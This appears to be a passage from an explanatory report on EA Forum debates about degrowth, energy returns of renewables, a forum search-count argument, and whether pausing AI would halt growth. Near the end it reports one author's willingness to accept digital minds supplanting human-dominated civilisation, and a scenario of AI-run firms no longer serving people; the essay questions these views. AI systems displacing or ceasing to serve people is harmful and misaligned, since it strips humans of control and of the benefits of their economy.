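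Participants also disagreed about whether clean energy can be plentiful. The critic thought solar power and other renewable sources could supply as much as people need. The author replied that they return too little energy for the energy spent on building them. If a source returns E units for each unit spent on it, the share left over for other uses is

**1 − 1/E**

A source that returns 20 units of energy for each unit used to produce it leaves 95% for society, one that returns 10 leaves 90%, and one that returns 2 leaves 50%. A moderate fall in the return therefore does little harm until the return gets very low. The critic thought solar power was well above the dangerous range, while the author thought storage and spare capacity would bring it closer. Engineers can measure most of this, although the author admitted that it is hard to calculate returns consistently across energy sources.

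Whether degrowth would greatly harm people is harder to measure. In a separate exchange on the forum, one writer said enormous humanitarian harm was inherent to degrowth, and another called this obviously untrue. A third said some readers find it plausible that rich countries could shrink their economies without such harm while others do not, and thought both writers should have been less certain.

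### What a count of search results can show

The 2024 thread cited a search of the EA Forum as proof that effective altruists had disregarded degrowth. The word "degrowth" produced 22 results and "AI" produced 5,287, about 240 times as many.

The count shows that they gave degrowth little attention, but not that they rejected it. All 22 results could have been favourable, and many of the 5,287 for "AI" could have been attacks on it. "AI" also covers an entire technology, while "degrowth" is one name for one position, so comparing "degrowth" with "AI pause" would have been fairer. A search for "degrowth" can also miss posts that use "post-growth" or "limits to growth".

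The count also doesn't show why there was so little discussion. Effective altruists might never have looked into degrowth, or they might have looked once, found it unconvincing and moved on. When a commenter asked which of these the complaint was about, the author said a bit of both, but mainly that effective altruists had dismissed degrowth without good reason. Supporting that claim would require reading the posts and judging their arguments. Bruers's post is clearly an attempt to engage with degrowth, though an incomplete one. The commenter also doubted that a few people's posts could represent the whole community.

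The same commenter suggested that the two movements clash partly because they disagree about other things. For example, effective altruists often cite charts showing a large fall in global poverty as evidence that aid and development can succeed, and Jason Hickel disputes those charts. A reader who distrusts him about poverty may then distrust him about growth. This may explain some of the hostility, but it doesn't show that either side is right about growth.

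### Whether pausing AI would mean stopping growth

Most supporters of an AI pause try to separate it from degrowth by saying they favour technology and growth, with AI as the single exception. A more recent EA Forum post argues that this position will become harder to defend. If AI can replace human labour, simple growth models predict that the economy will grow about ten times as fast or more, and that AI will account for nearly all of that growth. The author therefore thinks that stopping AI would mean stopping technological progress in general, and compares it to pausing electricity in 1880.

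Suppose an economy would grow by 20% a year with advanced AI and by 2% without it. After a ten-year pause, the economy would be 1.2 times its original size instead of 6.2 times. This is an enormous loss, and anyone who supports a long pause should admit it. But the economy would still be growing as fast as rich countries usually do, so people would not have to consume less than they do now.

A commenter on the post also expected growth to speed up despite a pause. The commenter thought that even if AI stopped becoming more intelligent in 2027, companies would still be finding uses for existing models, especially in robots, and that this alone could raise growth above 5% a year. The author doubted it, because many proposals for a pause would limit the supply of chips, which companies also need to train robots. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would restrict robot training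 much less than a general shortage of chips would.

The post's author also denies that AI is unusual in threatening to end the world. The author argues that farming destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers, whose cultures disappeared through violence and slavery, but that the wider world went on and became richer. On this view, digital minds could likewise carry on a valuable civilisation even if humans no longer dominated it. The author hopes for peaceful coexistence and would consider violence by AI a terrible tragedy, but would still accept the loss of the world we know in exchange for progress.

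This is mainly a disagreement about values. Someone who cares about the people alive today will not be consoled that other minds might flourish after them. AI systems also might not have experiences at all, in which case nobody would be left to benefit from the progress. Pueyo's thought experiment, in which firms trade with one another and no longer serve people, describes such an outcome.

Searches of the EA Forum and LessWrong find no response to O'Neill and colleagues' paper on the economic alignment problem, or to Schmelzer and Lange's more recent "The case for AI degrowth". No one in the exchanges discusses the claim that a growth economy would give AI the goal of growth.
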